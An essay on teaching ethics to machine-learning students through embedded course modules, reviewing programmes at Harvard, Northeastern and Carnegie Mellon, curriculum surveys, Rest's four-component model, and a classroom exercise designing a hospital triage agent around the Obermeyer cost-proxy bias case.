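# Teaching ethics to machine-learning practitioners through scenarios and reflective assessment

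## What ethics modules for machine-learning students are and what they aim to change

Ethics modules for machine-learning students are short units taught inside technical courses. Students get a realistic case involving a predictive system, decide what the system should do or whether anyone should build it, and then defend and examine that decision in discussion or in writing. Universities have put a good deal of effort into this teaching over the past decade. Some companies run versions of it for practitioners, the people who build or deploy such systems as a job.

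*Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2018) describes an early example from Harvard, a session called "Machine Learning and Discrimination" that a philosopher led in an ordinary introductory machine-learning course. After a brief presentation on what makes discrimination wrong, students considered an employer whose hiring practices produced outcomes that tracked applicants' race. The practices had a sound business rationale but were also a product of historical injustice, and whether they were discriminatory depended on the theory applied. On an anti-classification theory, the wrong lies in sorting people by race, so a procedure that never looks at race may be acceptable. The same procedure may be discriminatory on an anti-subordination theory, under which the wrong lies in keeping a disadvantaged group down. The class then discussed COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether an offender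 will reoffend, and the public argument over its use in parole hearings. Students also learned of a 2016 proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that some reasonable-sounding definitions of a fair risk score cannot all be satisfied at once, except in special cases. For the assignment, they had to design a hiring algorithm that would reduce the disparity between groups while still doing some good in the labour market, and defend their choices.

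That session was an *embedded module*, which is a short ethics unit within a technical course, often lasting one or two class sessions. A *standalone course* is devoted entirely to ethics. A *scenario* describes a situation in which the learner must make and defend a design or deployment decision. The hiring assignment was a scenario, but the opening case about the employer was not quite one, since the students only had to say whether somebody had done wrong.

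### Where the approach came from

Scenarios draw heavily on the case method of law and business schools. A teacher using that method tells a true story up to the point where someone faced a hard decision, then asks the students what they would do. The teacher is supposed to keep quiet about the right answer. In a retrospective case study, by contrast, students get the whole story and judge it with hindsight.

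Engineering's professional societies introduced codes of ethics and rules for licensing and accreditation, which eventually pushed university departments to teach some ethics, according to *Must computer science students learn about ethics?* (2019). The US National Society of Professional Engineers added a Board of Ethical Review in 1954. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), computing's main professional body, issued its first code of ethics in 1972 and revised it in 1992 and 2018.

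Doore, Trim and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Approaches for Teaching Responsible Computing*, describe the ethics teaching that many of today's lecturers probably had as students: lessons on professional honesty, post-mortems of crashes and system failures, and invented dilemmas such as the trolley problem. They see some merit in all of these, but doubt that case studies alone teach students to notice when they are about to make a decision with ethical implications. This seems right, because students reading about a disaster know from the start that something went wrong, while working engineers have no such warning when they make a decision.

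The Harvard programme began from a similar observation. Grosz and colleagues taught two popular electives that mixed ethics with computer science, and noticed that even students who cared about the ethics lost sight of it when absorbed in a technical design task. They decided to "habituate" students by raising ethical questions repeatedly in the technical courses themselves. In spring 2017 one doctoral student in philosophy wrote modules for four classes. By spring 2018 fourteen courses had taken part, and the students' ratings were good enough for Harvard to continue the programme.

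Others adopted the model. Horton and colleagues (2022) added a module to a technical course for first-year students, and in 2023 they compared one module with several. In *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, Dougherty (2026) counted Harvard's own modules up to autumn 2023 and found them in every major subfield of undergraduate computing except the theory of computation.

### Why departments embed, and why some hesitate

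Modules appeal partly for practical reasons. Computing degrees are full, so a new compulsory course has to replace something else, while a module takes a class session or less. Even a module can meet resistance. In a 2023 survey by Smith and colleagues of nearly 140 computing instructors, mostly in the US, 40% agreed that ethics takes students' attention away from core computing. Dougherty responds to complaints about crowded syllabuses by arguing that machine learning and software engineering are under the same pressure and have found room anyway.

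Ethics teachers are also scarce. O'Shea (2024), in *Evaluating UK academics' perspectives of ethics education within computer science degree programmes*, surveyed 32 computing academics, 91% of whom had no training in the subject. The sample is small, but Stavrakakis and colleagues (2021) found signs of the same shortage in a larger survey of 61 universities in 23 European countries. Just over a third of the universities taught no computing ethics. Among those, 73% blamed a lack of time, 73% a lack of available staff and 50% a lack of expertise.

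Embedding spreads a few specialists across more courses but does not end the shortage. According to the later magazine version of *Embedded EthiCS*, one philosophy teaching assistant can cover three or four courses a term, but a department with no philosophers to borrow still lacks the expertise. When Greer and Wolf (2020) interviewed department chairs and lecturers about what stops them embedding ethics, they cited a lack of expertise, time and teaching materials. Two of these barriers are also standard reasons for embedding.

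The better argument is that students who are taught ethics in a separate room by a separate teacher may conclude that it is somebody else's responsibility. Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) note in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* that a growing number of scholars hold this view, and they cite work going back to 1997 in which students found the lessons of ethics courses hard to apply to their own work. This does not prove that a module does better, since students could dismiss a single ethics session in a machine-learning course just as easily.

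*‘Do I Have to Take This Class?’* (Weichert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises a review of AI ethics syllabuses by Raji and colleagues (2021), who doubt the wider strategy of adding ethics to computing degrees. They argue that teaching aimed at individual morality barely changes how students do research or build applications, and that rushed courses encourage engineers to see themselves as lone saviours. They would rather focus on institutional practices, law and policy. Most computing teachers, however, seem to want more ethics teaching. *Considerations for Improving Comprehensive Undergraduate Computing Ethics Education* (Barkhuff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 318 of them in the US, most of whom favoured a standalone course as well as embedded teaching.

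### What the curriculum guidelines ask

About once a decade, professional societies publish guidelines on what a computer science degree should contain. A joint task force of the ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence released the current edition, *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (CS2023; Kumar, Raj and colleagues, 2024), in January 2024. It divides the subject into seventeen areas and includes society and ethics in most of them. The artificial intelligence area has its own unit on applications and societal impact.

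The 2001 guidelines recommended 16 core hours under the heading *Social, Ethical, and Professional Issues*, and the 2013 edition also recommended 16. In CS2023, the ACM (2024) and its partners doubled this to 32, with 18 hours for what every graduate must know and 14 for deeper study. They want the teaching to start in the first year, and they call relying on a dedicated course alone "explicitly against the spirit" of the recommendations unless a programme has a strong practical reason to do so.

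Computing courses regularly ask for ethical analysis from students who have never studied moral philosophy, though nobody expects students to write a proof by induction before they take discrete mathematics. In the same chapter, the task force supports embedding ethics in technical courses but concedes that one unit, on methods of ethical analysis, does not fit readily into them. It leaves that unit for someone else to teach.

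### How many programmes require ethics

The guidelines are only recommendations. ABET, which accredits American computing degrees, requires programmes to prepare students to make ethically informed judgements, but it does not require an ethics course. Estimates of what programmes require depend a lot on how one counts.

Weichert and colleagues read the published degree requirements of 250 bachelor's programmes, mostly at highly ranked or research-heavy universities, and looked only for standalone ethics courses. Barkhuff and Zegura (2026), in *Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science*, drew a random sample of American four-year programmes and counted ethics teaching whether as a standalone course or within other courses. In two older American counts, Quinn (2006) and Blumenthal (2021) looked for required courses.

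| Count | Programmes | Form of teaching | Share requiring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn (2006), in Weichert and colleagues | 50, US | Course | 55% in the computing department, 15% outside it |
| Blumenthal (2021), in Doore and colleagues | 500, US | Standalone course | 45% in the computing department, 7% in philosophy |
| Weichert and colleagues (2025) | 250, in 33 countries | Standalone course | 33% |
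| Barkhuff and Zegura (2026) | 100, US | Standalone or embedded | 55% |

Dougherty compares the two recent figures, 33% and 55%, and points out that they measure different things. The share of universities requiring a course also varies by location and type. In the count by Weichert and colleagues, 45% of US public universities required one, against 26% of US private universities and 24% of universities elsewhere. The figure for all US universities was 40%. Nearly half of all 250 programmes offered no ethics course, even as an elective. More prestigious universities do not seem more likely to require one. Among US universities in the world top 200 for computer science, those that offered no course ranked higher on average (65) than those that required one (120).

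Blumenthal found that 52% of American programmes required a standalone ethics course, and Barkhuff and Zegura found that 55% required ethics either as a standalone course or embedded in other courses. If the samples were comparable, embedded teaching would add almost nothing to the total. They were drawn five years apart and in different ways, so this inference is loose, but it fits how modules come about. A lecturer agrees to give up a class session and the degree requirements don't change, so counting requirements probably misses a lot of embedded teaching.

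The evidence on machine-learning courses is older. Saltz and colleagues (2019) found that 12% of technical machine-learning courses had any ethics content, and Dougherty was still citing that figure in November 2026. The share is very likely higher now, though how much higher is unknown.

### Four things a module might change

The most useful account of what an ethics module should change in students comes from James Rest, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota who studied moral development. He divided moral action into four processes and held that a person needs all of them to act well.

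Take an engineer who is training a model to rank job applications, using a company's past hiring decisions as the examples to learn from.

1. **Sensitivity.** The engineer notices that there is an ethical question here at all. Past managers may have marked down people with career breaks, the model will copy them, and many of those people will be mothers. Sensitivity includes seeing whom the system affects, how they would regard it, and what else one could do.
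2. **Judgement.** The engineer works out which action is right or defensible, and why. Removing the career-break field might be enough, or the model might recover the same information from employment dates. Perhaps the past decisions are the wrong thing to predict in the first place.
3. **Motivation.** The engineer puts the right action ahead of other things worth wanting, such as the launch date, a bonus or the manager's good opinion.
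4. **Carrying it through.** Rest called this component moral character. The engineer raises the problem, keeps at it after the first refusal, and has the skill to build and test the alternative.

An engineer can fail at any of these points even after doing well at the others. Someone who never notices the career breaks does not need a better theory of discrimination, and another case discussion would do little to help someone who noticed them and reasoned well but kept quiet. Across reviews of several professions, moral judgement scores have explained only about 10 to 15 percent of the variation in moral behaviour.

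A course can therefore improve one component without improving the other three. The stated aims of Harvard's modules were to teach students to identify ethical problems, which is sensitivity, to reason about them, which is judgement, and to communicate their conclusions. Communication helps with carrying a decision through, but is only a small part of doing so. Grosz and colleagues also hope to *habituate* students, a more ambitious aim that begins to address the last two components. They expect this to come from repetition across many courses, and say that no single course will achieve it.

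Researchers have not measured Rest's four components equally. Bebeau (2002), in *The defining issues test and the four component model*, reviewed studies of professional education and found that most tested only judgement. Jagger (2011), in *Ethical Sensitivity*, took more care, giving the same group of computing undergraduates one score for sensitivity, based on their analysis of a dilemma, and another for change in judgement, based on a standard test. Evaluations of ethics teaching in computing often measure things outside the four components, such as whether students enjoyed the session or feel more confident about handling ethical issues. Students could become more confident without improving in any of the four.

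Students may recognize an ethical problem with an employer and still apply for a job there. Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the US, all from institutions that taught some AI ethics. They asked which companies each person had applied to and which issues troubled them, such as military use of their work or invasion of privacy. When the answers conflicted, the researchers pointed this out and asked why. Many respondents had seen the problem and still applied, citing money or the belief that every employer had ethical problems. Most ranked pay, location and workplace culture above ethical concerns. The study had no comparison group without ethics teaching, so it cannot show whether the teaching affected those choices.

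## How a module is built into a technical course

A module that lasts one or two class sessions can hardly work on all four of Rest's components, so its designer has to decide early what to leave out. Designers everywhere follow much the same steps. They choose a technical topic that involves a real ethical choice, set a goal, write the case, plan the session, set an assignment and grade it. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, by Kopec, Magnani and colleagues, gives an unusually detailed, session-by-session account of two modules taught at Northeastern University in Boston in autumn 2021. One was part of Foundations of Artificial Intelligence and the other of Data Mining/Machine Learning 1, both undergraduate courses.

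### Choosing a topic and a goal

In *Embedded EthiCS*, the Harvard team recommends that the computing lecturer and the philosopher agree on the topic before term starts, so the philosopher has time to learn the technical material. They found that sessions worked best when the technical material led to an issue students already cared about, such as privacy.

In *Ethics Incorporation*, Grodsky and Danaditya (2021) describe how they chose topics for ethics activities in an introductory machine-learning course, usually of around 100 students, at Carnegie Mellon University. With the course's teacher, Pat Virtue, they went through the fifteen-week syllabus looking for techniques that naturally raise an ethical question. Decision trees led to explainability, meaning whether anyone can say why a model reached a particular decision. They also designed an activity for recommender systems and noted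 that the first lecture could cover unrepresentative datasets. They thought regularization and overfitting might work too, but left those for a later version.

The University of Toronto's third-year machine-learning course includes a two-hour class on the objectives of recommender systems, which are the quantities the systems learn to maximise, such as clicks or viewing time. This is a good topic because someone, usually an engineer, has to write down the objective before training starts. Most teachers seem to choose more familiar topics. *More Than “If Time Allows”* (Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, 2020) examined 20 technical AI courses in the US that mentioned ethics and found that bias, fairness and privacy were by far the most common topics.

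Choosing a topic in advance does not help much with student projects, where the ethical question depends on what each student builds. Saltz, Skirpan and colleagues (2019), in *Integrating ethics within machine learning courses*, therefore used a systematic literature review to develop a framework of questions for teams to address during a machine-learning project. They report that in a pilot with 85 students, the framework helped students identify and articulate the main ethical considerations in their own projects. Their summary of the pilot mentions no comparison group. Students using a list of likely problems would also be expected to find more problems, so a harder test would be whether they still notice them after the list is taken away.

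The companion paper *Data science ethical considerations* (Saltz and Dewar, 2019) reviewed 80 publications and sorted the concerns it found by project phase. Privacy, misuse and accuracy belong to the phases in which a team collects and prepares data. Harm to people or groups, subjective choices in the model's design and misreading of its results come later, during modelling, evaluation and deployment. The review found no ethical theme in the literature for the first phase, when a team works out what the project is for. Saltz and Dewar added two considerations for that phase: who might be harmed, and who on the team is accountable. The gap matters for teaching because the first phase is when it is easiest to decide against building the system.

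Lists of ethics questions are easy to find. Data Science PM's *10 data science ethics questions*, written for project teams, includes questions about how a team knows its data is valid for the intended use and how people are likely to misinterpret the results.

The goal comes next, and universities differ a lot here. Grodsky and Danaditya wrote a narrow one for each activity. For explainability, students should be able to define the concept and describe its consequences in a real application. Northeastern's goals are broader. Kopec and colleagues had noticed that many students regard technology as a neutral tool whose users carry all the responsibility, or expect a compliance department to deal with ethics later. Their modules try to instil four attitudes instead:

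- Choices that involve values come up throughout the design process.
- Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice they make.
- The law does not settle whether a design choice is morally acceptable.
- Moral problems don't always have purely technical solutions, so designers need expertise from other disciplines.

These are beliefs about the job, and they come closest to what Rest called sensitivity. A student could hold all four and still reason badly about a particular case.

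The University of Toronto also wants its modules to connect ethics strongly to the course content, make students feel safe sharing their opinions, be enjoyable, and generate enthusiasm for learning more. None of these goals is explicitly about reasoning, which is reasonable for a first encounter if later teaching covers it, but a module could meet all four without improving students' judgement.

### Writing the case

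*Ethics Training Agents* (2026) criticises many existing modules for relying on rare and extreme disasters, which make ethics look like an occasional emergency when it ought to be part of ordinary design work. Another reason to avoid disasters is that students resist scenarios in which they think they have little power to act, according to a 2024 review by Padiyath that Dougherty cites. He recommends tying the question to decisions the students will actually make as designers. Choosing which past records to train on is one such decision, but very few graduates will ever be asked whether a company should sell its software to an army.

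Cases also need some detail. Virtue, the Carnegie Mellon teacher, asked for specific cases and questions so that nobody would have to improvise the discussion. In response, Grodsky and Danaditya supplied material from research papers and real events, including Amazon's hiring tool and skin-cancer software that may work less well on dark skin.

### Two modules, minute by minute

Meica Magnani taught the module in Foundations of Artificial Intelligence, and Vance Ricks taught the one in Data Mining/Machine Learning 1. Each module had two 100-minute sessions. Kopec and colleagues give an approximate breakdown of how the time was used.

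| Session | Lecture | Small groups | Whole-class discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence, first: self-driving cars | 30 min | 30 min | 40 min |
| Artificial intelligence, second: sources of bias | 15 min | 45 min | 40 min |
| Machine learning, first: fair hiring | 40 min | 40 min | 20 min |
| Machine learning, second: values analysis | 60 min | 10 min | 30 min |

Magnani started with the Moral Machine, an MIT website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car should hit when it cannot avoid everyone. Students worked through its dilemmas in small groups and picked out the features that seemed ethically relevant. Such rare disasters make poor cases, but Magnani used the site partly as something to criticise. The class discussed whether a survey of public intuitions is a good guide to how such cars should behave, a question that requires distinguishing what people think is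 right from what is right.

Magnani then introduced Value Sensitive Design, a different approach that tries to build ethical values into engineering systematically. Its first tool is a *stakeholder analysis*, which lists everyone a system affects, directly or indirectly, along with their interests and where those interests conflict. Students suggested technical or policy changes that might ease the conflicts over self-driving cars, then criticised one another's suggestions. The session ended with the question of how widespread use of the cars might change institutions and norms.

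The second session was about how bias gets into automated decisions. Bias can come from an institution's goals, an individual designer, or training data distorted by past injustice. In groups, students examined real examples such as facial recognition and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child-welfare staff decide which reports to investigate. They had to work out the likely sources of bias, the harm it could cause, and the social or historical conditions that might make that harm worse.

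Ricks opened his module on fairness with recent failures, including Zoom's automatic backgrounds, which did not work properly for dark-skinned users. Groups then tried to say what makes treatment and outcomes fair, which led to two philosophical accounts. On a *procedural* account, an outcome is fair if it came about in a fair way. On a *patterned* account, fairness depends on how outcomes are distributed.

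The groups then played Survival of the Best Fit, a web game created by students at NYU Abu Dhabi in which players try to design a fair hiring procedure. Afterwards, the class checked whether anybody's procedure satisfied both accounts. Ricks finished with a lecture on where unfairness comes from and how to reduce it, using COMPAS as one of the examples and pausing periodically for discussion.

In the second session, Ricks separated legal from moral fairness and introduced *values analysis*, which extends a stakeholder analysis to the values at stake, the trade-offs between them and the design choices that settle those trade-offs. The class tried it on the hiring game and on an imaginary algorithm for university admissions. The algorithm's stakeholders would include admissions officers, who would use it directly, and schools whose pupils stopped getting places, which would be affected indirectly.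 Ricks's module also examined the case for rejecting some models on ethical or political grounds even if their predictions were perfect. Machine-learning students probably need this discussion more than most students, because the rest of their course teaches them to improve predictions.

Over the two sessions, Magnani lectured for about 45 minutes and Ricks for about 100. Kopec and colleagues pooled their main results across all five courses that hosted modules that term, so those results don't show whether Magnani's extra group work and discussion made a difference.

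### The assignment and the mark

Both Northeastern modules ended with a take-home values analysis. Magnani's students worked alone for about an hour as part of their regular problem set. They chose an AI application, such as autonomous weapons or care robots, and described its direct and indirect stakeholders, the conflicts between their values and the worst that could happen if its use became widespread. Ricks's students worked in groups on the admissions algorithm, which the class had already discussed, so a group with good notes had a head start. I expect Magnani's version to reveal more about what a student had learned, because it required applying the method to something new.

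Neither assignment asked students to build anything, but some of Harvard's did, or came close. *Embedded EthiCS* describes a design course that put the ethics questions into the final project. Students had to say whether they would be obliged to make their own product usable by people with disabilities if they sold it. For theory courses, Dougherty suggests a method that takes less work. Students add a short commentary to an exercise they already do, naming a real system that relies on the result they have just proved and one feature of the situation that the mathematics leaves out.

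The Harvard team wants the assignment to count towards the course grade, even if only a little. At Carnegie Mellon, Grodsky and Danaditya planned to give ethics 3% of the grade. Two online discussion posts would earn half a percent each, and a group pitch for a socially useful application and a review of another group's pitch would earn 1% each. Students would get full marks for work that was complete, on time and relevant. This makes marking the work of 100 students manageable, but better reasoning earns no extra credit.

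Harder marking can lead students to write whatever satisfies the rubric, the written list of criteria. Padiyath's review reports this tendency among students who see no value in the ethics work and are graded only on their performance. At Northeastern, Magnani and Ricks wrote the rubrics and computer science graduate teaching assistants applied them. *Practising responsibility* (Nissim, Patti and Savoldi, 2025) describes a standalone course on ethics in language technology at the University of Groningen that avoids some of the pressure to write to a rubric. Its weekly assignments are compulsory but ungraded, and the marks come from a final group project with individual reflections. A two-session module has no time for that much practice.

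### Who teaches, and what it costs

At Harvard, a philosopher designs the session with the computing lecturer and then leads it. Northeastern created two permanent teaching posts shared between philosophy and computer science, held by Magnani and Ricks. Dougherty thinks a computing lecturer can teach the ethics without a philosopher, by spending ten to fifteen minutes on a question after a technical result. He tells colleagues who say they have no training in ethics that they only have to ask the question, and that students benefit from seeing a teacher who does not claim to know the answer.

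This is fair, but someone still has to tell a good answer from a bad one. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) warns that embedded teaching depends heavily on the instructor's ethical expertise. Dougherty acknowledges that he has only argued for his position and has no data on it.

In *Incorporating Ethics in Computing Courses*, a survey by Smith, Payne and colleagues (2023), 71.5% of computing teachers rejected the idea that staff from departments like philosophy or sociology should teach ethics in their place. Two-thirds felt confident about including ethics in their courses, but one respondent worried that colleagues with no background in the subject would "do it poorly".

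Harvard and Northeastern disagree about how much a good module requires. *Embedded EthiCS* says the computing lecturer should take a full part in the design, insist on an assignment that counts, attend and join in the session, and raise ethical issues at other points in the course. In the later magazine version, the Harvard team calls the lecturer's design work and involvement in class "crucial". They also ask for administrative support and for money to pay teaching assistants and postdoctoral fellows, some senior enough to train the others.

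Northeastern's team built some of its 2021 modules with very little input from the computing lecturers, because of the pandemic and scheduling trouble, and not all of the lecturers took an active part in class. The team had no philosophy doctoral students to call on and used no postdocs for that term's modules. Magnani and Ricks covered seven sections of five courses, with a starting enrolment of 462, for the equivalent of one course in their teaching loads. Kopec and colleagues found that students' attitudes shifted modestly and that students viewed the modules favourably, and concluded that Harvard had overstated both requirements.

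The Northeastern team's evidence does not support everything they claim. They had no comparison group, and they did not compare modules with and without an involved lecturer. Some modules were revisions of earlier ones that computing lecturers had helped to create, and a Mozilla grant had supported the programme at the start. They also suspect that their assignments were more modest than other universities' because they had too few people to grade them. Still, Harvard's claim that an involved lecturer is "crucial" rests on its team's experience of running its own programme, which is no stronger as evidence. Both teams agree that an involved lecturer helps. Northeastern has shown that a department can run modules on this scale without one, which is the more useful finding for departments with little money and no doctoral programme in philosophy.

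### Why teachers leave ethics out

In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 42 teachers had left ethics out of the course they described. Their reasons fell into six groups:

- They preferred to leave it to another course or department.
- Other topics had priority.
- They saw no connection between ethics and their material.
- They did not control the curriculum.
- They lacked time, incentives or encouragement.
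- They thought ethics would distract students from core computing.

In this group alone, 40% agreed that ethics takes attention away from core computing. Among all respondents, 76% said that it does not take away from students' ability to learn core topics. Concern about time was more common, with 68% of all respondents agreeing that ethics demands a substantial time commitment from the teacher. The survey invitation mentioned ethics, so teachers with no interest in it probably did not take part, and the true level of resistance may be higher.

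Machine-learning teachers have less excuse than most for leaving ethics out of their courses. One respondent who taught algorithms could not think of a relevant ethical issue, but said that ethics would already be included in a machine-learning course, "where the connection is obvious".

Teachers who included ethics most often named online materials as their most helpful resource, followed by collaboration with people at their own institution. They were also more likely than those who did not to have a professional community to discuss the subject with. Smith and colleagues take this as a reason to build such communities. They may be right, although teachers who already care about ethics would also be more likely to seek one out.

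Some teachers also worry about politics. Dougherty considers this the most serious objection to teaching ethics in technical courses, and accepts that one-sided teaching damages trust. He proposes asking questions without supplying the conclusions, and grading students on the quality of their reasoning, whatever position they take.

### One visit or a whole term

A single module can make ethics look as much like an extra as a separate course does when a visitor teaches one session and the class then returns to its technical material. Harvard's questionnaire for its pilot, for example, asked students to rate "the ethics guest lecture". Virtue had tried a single ethics class at the end of a course at Carnegie Mellon and found it less effective than it might have been.

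The main argument for having the lecturer present and making the module's mark count is that both show students the module is a core part of the course. The Harvard team believes they do, but Northeastern's survey did not test whether students got that message.

Guest lectures can be made part of a course rather than an extra. *Ethics Education in Context* (Skirpan, Beard and colleagues, 2018) describes a five-week course on human-centred computing for 31 students, with ethics taught throughout and five guest lecturers. After a privacy lawyer explained the EU's new data protection rules, students applied them right away, spending an hour checking their own project designs for violations and considering how to fix them.

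The other reply is to repeat the modules, which the Harvard team hopes will make ethical thinking a habit, though *Embedded EthiCS* calls this a hypothesis. Modules in a standard machine-learning course also reach students whom an elective misses, both those who can't get a place and those who aren't interested enough to apply. Harvard's two ethics electives had places for 24 to 36 students each and drew 140 to 150 applicants, so most applicants could not get in.

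Some teachers go further and put ethics into every week. *Teaching Probabilistic Machine Learning in the Liberal Arts* (Yacoby, 2026) describes a course taught at Wellesley College in autumn 2024 that pairs each new technique with a real case that challenges its value. The course's recurring example is the Intergalactic Hypothetical Hospital, a fictional hospital that wants to use its patient data to improve care. Students learn most new methods as solutions to problems at the hospital, and then discuss what could go wrong.

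One lesson concerns maximum likelihood, a standard way to fit a model by choosing the settings that make the observed data most probable. In ordinary regression, this means minimising the average squared error, which favours the majority. Suppose a hospital predicts a single recovery time for everyone, when 90 patients in 100 need 10 days and the other 10 need 20. The best prediction by this standard is 11 days, which is one day out for most patients and nine days out for the rest. Yacoby's students discuss why they had accepted the method without question. They then add a latent variable, one that the data does not record, and work out whether it reduces the problem. The ethical question is taught through the technical exercise rather than in a guest lecture.

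Twelve of the sixteen students answered an anonymous survey at the end of the course. All twelve said the mathematics had improved their understanding of the ethics, and nine said the ethics had improved their understanding of the mathematics. There was no comparison group, and the students had chosen the course as an elective. Yacoby names two obstacles to copying the course: many lecturers feel unqualified to teach ethics, and the discussions relied on trust within a class designed for 18. Northeastern's modules, by comparison, had to serve 462 students.

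## Designing a healthcare triage agent as a class exercise

Emergency triage suits a machine-learning class because it is an ordinary prediction problem in which mistakes clearly hurt people. Staff sort arriving patients by how urgently they need care, often using the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least). In the exercise, small teams design an agent (software that can question patients and act on their answers) to do some of this sorting.

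There seems to be no published evaluation of a triage module for machine-learning students, and the University of Toronto's *Modules*, a public list of its ethics classes, has none on triage. The exercise borrows heavily from the closest examples, two modules about a healthcare algorithm from Harvard's undergraduate machine-learning course, CS 181.

The brief is short. A city hospital wants an agent that talks to patients as they arrive, reads their vital signs and proposes the order in which staff should see them. Each team has to decide:

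- what the agent predicts
- which data it may use
- what it may do without a clinician
- when it must hand a patient over
- who answers for a mistake

Teams may also advise the hospital not to build it.

The teacher releases the material in stages, so that teams commit to a design before they learn how a similar one failed. Lasater-Guttmann (2023), in *Moral Responsibility in Development*, describes a 75-minute session run this way in spring 2022. After a 20-minute lecture, students made a series of design choices, and the whole class regrouped after each part. They didn't work on the failure that had actually happened until the last part.

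### What the agent predicts

Hospital records contain no measure of true urgency, so each team needs a target from the records that can stand in for it, such as the urgency level staff gave to past patients, whether a patient was later admitted, or the cost of the patient's care. Lasater-Guttmann gave students a similar list of ways to approximate healthcare need and had them pick one and predict its ethical consequences.

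Once the teams have chosen, the teacher introduces a real case. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that US health systems used to select patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The software was used for long-term care, not emergency triage, but the design problem is similar. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but the manufacturer had trained the software to predict how much each patient's care would cost. The paper is only seven pages long, and Stoyanovich and Wood list it as a reading for a data science course at New York University in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

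Obermeyer and colleagues had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median risk score, Black patients' later costs were $5,147 and White patients' were $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

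The two results are consistent because the health system spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers point to barriers such as transport and work commitments, and to discrimination and distrust. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were, even though the software did not use race as an input. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health closed. In the simulation, the Black share of patients automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

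For a class, the most useful part is probably a separate experiment. The researchers trained three new models on the same data, changing only the target, and compared the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
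| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the target it was trained for, so accuracy cannot show which target is right. The right target depends on what the programme is for. Someone who mainly wants to save money can defend the first row, but someone who wants the sickest patients to get help will prefer the last. This step is meant to teach students that choosing a target is a value judgement, even if it looks like a technical detail.

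The manufacturer had understandable reasons for its choice, since saving money was one of the programme's aims and predicting cost was standard in the industry. Lasater-Guttmann found this the most contested part of the case and recommends explaining to students why a company would make this choice. The repair was fairly simple. Working with the manufacturer, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced the target with an index combining health and cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. With the original target, in national data on about 3.7 million patients, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. The new target reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

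Teams then return to their own target. The obvious choice is the urgency level that staff gave past patients, but a model trained on it will learn to copy the staff's mistakes too. Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, cite studies in which urgency levels differed by patients' race, ethnicity, sex and primary language. Hospital admission is also a flawed target because it depends partly on whether a bed was free. Each team should write down which patients its target is most likely to misjudge.

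The same lesson works with other technical material. In the University of Toronto's *Embedded Ethics Module* for an algorithms course, students first work out, for homework, how to deliver as many vaccine doses as possible from suppliers to countries. In class, they look for ethical problems in their solutions or in the assignment itself.

### Which data it may use

Pope (2024) describes a useful activity from the spring 2023 version of CS 181 in *Bias in Machine Learning Design*. Before hearing how the healthcare algorithm had turned out, students considered three sources of information about a patient's needs: insurance claims, electronic health records, and social factors such as housing and education. They had to argue for or against using each one, which brought out conflicts between privacy and accuracy. In the triage exercise, a patient's housing record might improve a prediction,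 but someone who comes in with chest pain has not agreed to have that record searched.

Data can also mislead in less obvious ways. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model that relied on colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These are not relevant to stroke but identify people who use a lot of healthcare, so the model may work less well for people who rarely see a doctor.

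Some students will propose deleting fields such as race and language to keep the agent fair. The cost-prediction software had no race field and was still biased. Deleting the fields altogether also makes bias harder to find. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, could not check for differences between ethnic groups because the hospital they studied did not record ethnicity. Teams should therefore make two lists, one of the data the agent may use for predictions and one of the data the hospital needs to check those predictions.

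### What it may do alone, and when it must hand over

The next two decisions depend on how well current systems perform. Nedos and colleagues tested seven language models on 39,375 real cases from a university hospital in Thessaloniki, comparing the models' urgency levels with those that emergency doctors had assigned. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and which counts larger disagreements more heavily. The best model, DeepSeek, scored 0.467 and the worst, the fast version of GPT-5, scored 0.176. When predicting who needed admission, DeepSeek and Qwen wrongly admitted far more patients than they wrongly sent home, while the slower "thinking" version of GPT-5 wrongly sent home more than it wrongly admitted.

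Those models worked from notes that staff had already written, but the agent in the brief has to conduct the conversation itself. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on triage conversations revealed a piece at a time. All six scored between 0.59 and 0.70 on complete written records and lower on the conversations, and revealing more of a conversation did not significantly help. The models based their answers mostly on the first four turns, in which the patient says what is wrong. They could identify warning signs in later turns, but those signs did not improve their decisions.

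One of the experiments resembles the handover decision. At each stage, a model could commit to an urgency level or wait for more of the conversation. Most models committed early, while three experienced clinicians tended to wait. On the same 50 conversations, the clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.943, and the best model scored 0.295. The conversations were simulated because privacy rules protect real ones. Newer models may do better, so a teacher with access to one could have students repeat a small version of the test.

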